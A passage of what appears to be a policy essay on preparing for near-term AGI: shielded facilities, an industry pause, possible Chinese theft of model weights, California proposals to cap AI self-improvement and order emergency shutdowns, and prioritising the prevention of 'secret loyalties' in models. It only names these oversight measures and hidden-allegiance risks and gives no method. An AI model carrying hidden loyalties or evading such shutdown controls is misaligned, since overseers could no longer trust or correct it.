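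Shielded buildings and new chips take years to design and build. AI may shorten the design work, but it can't speed up construction or security vetting nearly as much. Starting on them now makes sense mainly if the shortest AGI forecasts are wrong or governments slow AI down.

Lifland and colleagues would put such a slowdown first. They want the whole industry to pause, or at least slow down substantially, and then governments to reach an international agreement. A slowdown competes with security for politicians' attention, but the two also depend on each other. If a secure facility takes 18 months to build and dangerous models are 12 months away, a six-month pause could allow the facility to be ready in time. A pause is also safer if rivals can't steal the leader's work while it waits. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably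 steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

New laws could also arrive in time. Hashim and colleagues admit that the prospects for a federal law look grim if only a few months remain, but they have more hope for the states. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended letting the state cap how much AI is used to improve itself and order emergency shutdowns. The incoming governor promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

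A California law like that would restrain private companies but probably not a federal project, so it might help only if there are several projects. With so little time, that may not matter much, because several companies share the lead today and a merger would take time to organise. If there is a 90% chance that several projects will still exist when the law is needed, a point of quality that the law adds only under several projects is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, compared with 0.6 for a point from a robust measure. Robustness to the number of projects is worth most when that number is hard to predict, and over the next year it may be fairly predictable. Over that period, preventing secret loyalties and improving security deserve priority only if they are also quick and effective for the companies that exist now.
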